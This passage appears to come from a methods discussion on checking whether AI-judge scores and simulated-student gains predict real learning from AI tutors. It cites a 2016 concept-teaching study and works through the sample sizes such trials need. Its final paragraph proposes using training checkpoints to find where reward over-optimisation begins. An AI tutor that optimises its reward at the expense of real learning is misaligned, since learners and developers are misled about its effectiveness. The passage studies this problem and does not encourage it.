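A trial of one tutor can show whether that tutor improved, but not whether an AI judge's score or a simulated student's gain generally predicts how much real learners learn. To test that, researchers would have to compare several tutors, each with its own group of learners.

Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues did something similar in 2016, before language-model tutors existed. People had to work out a hidden rule, such as "multiples of seven", from examples that a teaching policy chose for them. The researchers simulated the policies under three models of how people form such concepts, then tested every policy on real learners. The policies that planned ahead using a student model generally beat random examples, but none beat the simpler policies on every task. The best student model also varied from task to task, even in this small, artificial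 setting.

A similar study of language-model tutors would need more tutors than developers might expect. With five tutors, the correlation between score and learning must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold falls to 0.63 with ten tutors and 0.44 with 20.

Noise in the measured learning makes this harder. Suppose the tutors' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, in units of the test's standard deviation. With 100 learners per tutor, each average has a standard error of 0.1, so half of the variance between the measured averages is noise. Even a score that predicted true learning perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured averages, or 0.89 if each tutor had 400 learners. Testing ten tutors with 400 learners each would take 4,000 learners, about as many as a single two-group trial that assigns whole classes.

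A cheaper version would use one training run. The developer saves copies of the tutor during training and tests four of them on learners: the starting model, one from early in training, the one that an independent judge rates highest, and the last. If learning rises along with the reward and then falls, the fall marks where over-optimisation begins for people. With 392 learners for each copy, the trial needs 1,568 learners. However, the later copies may differ from one another by less than 0.2 standard deviations, and a trial of this size would often miss a difference that small.
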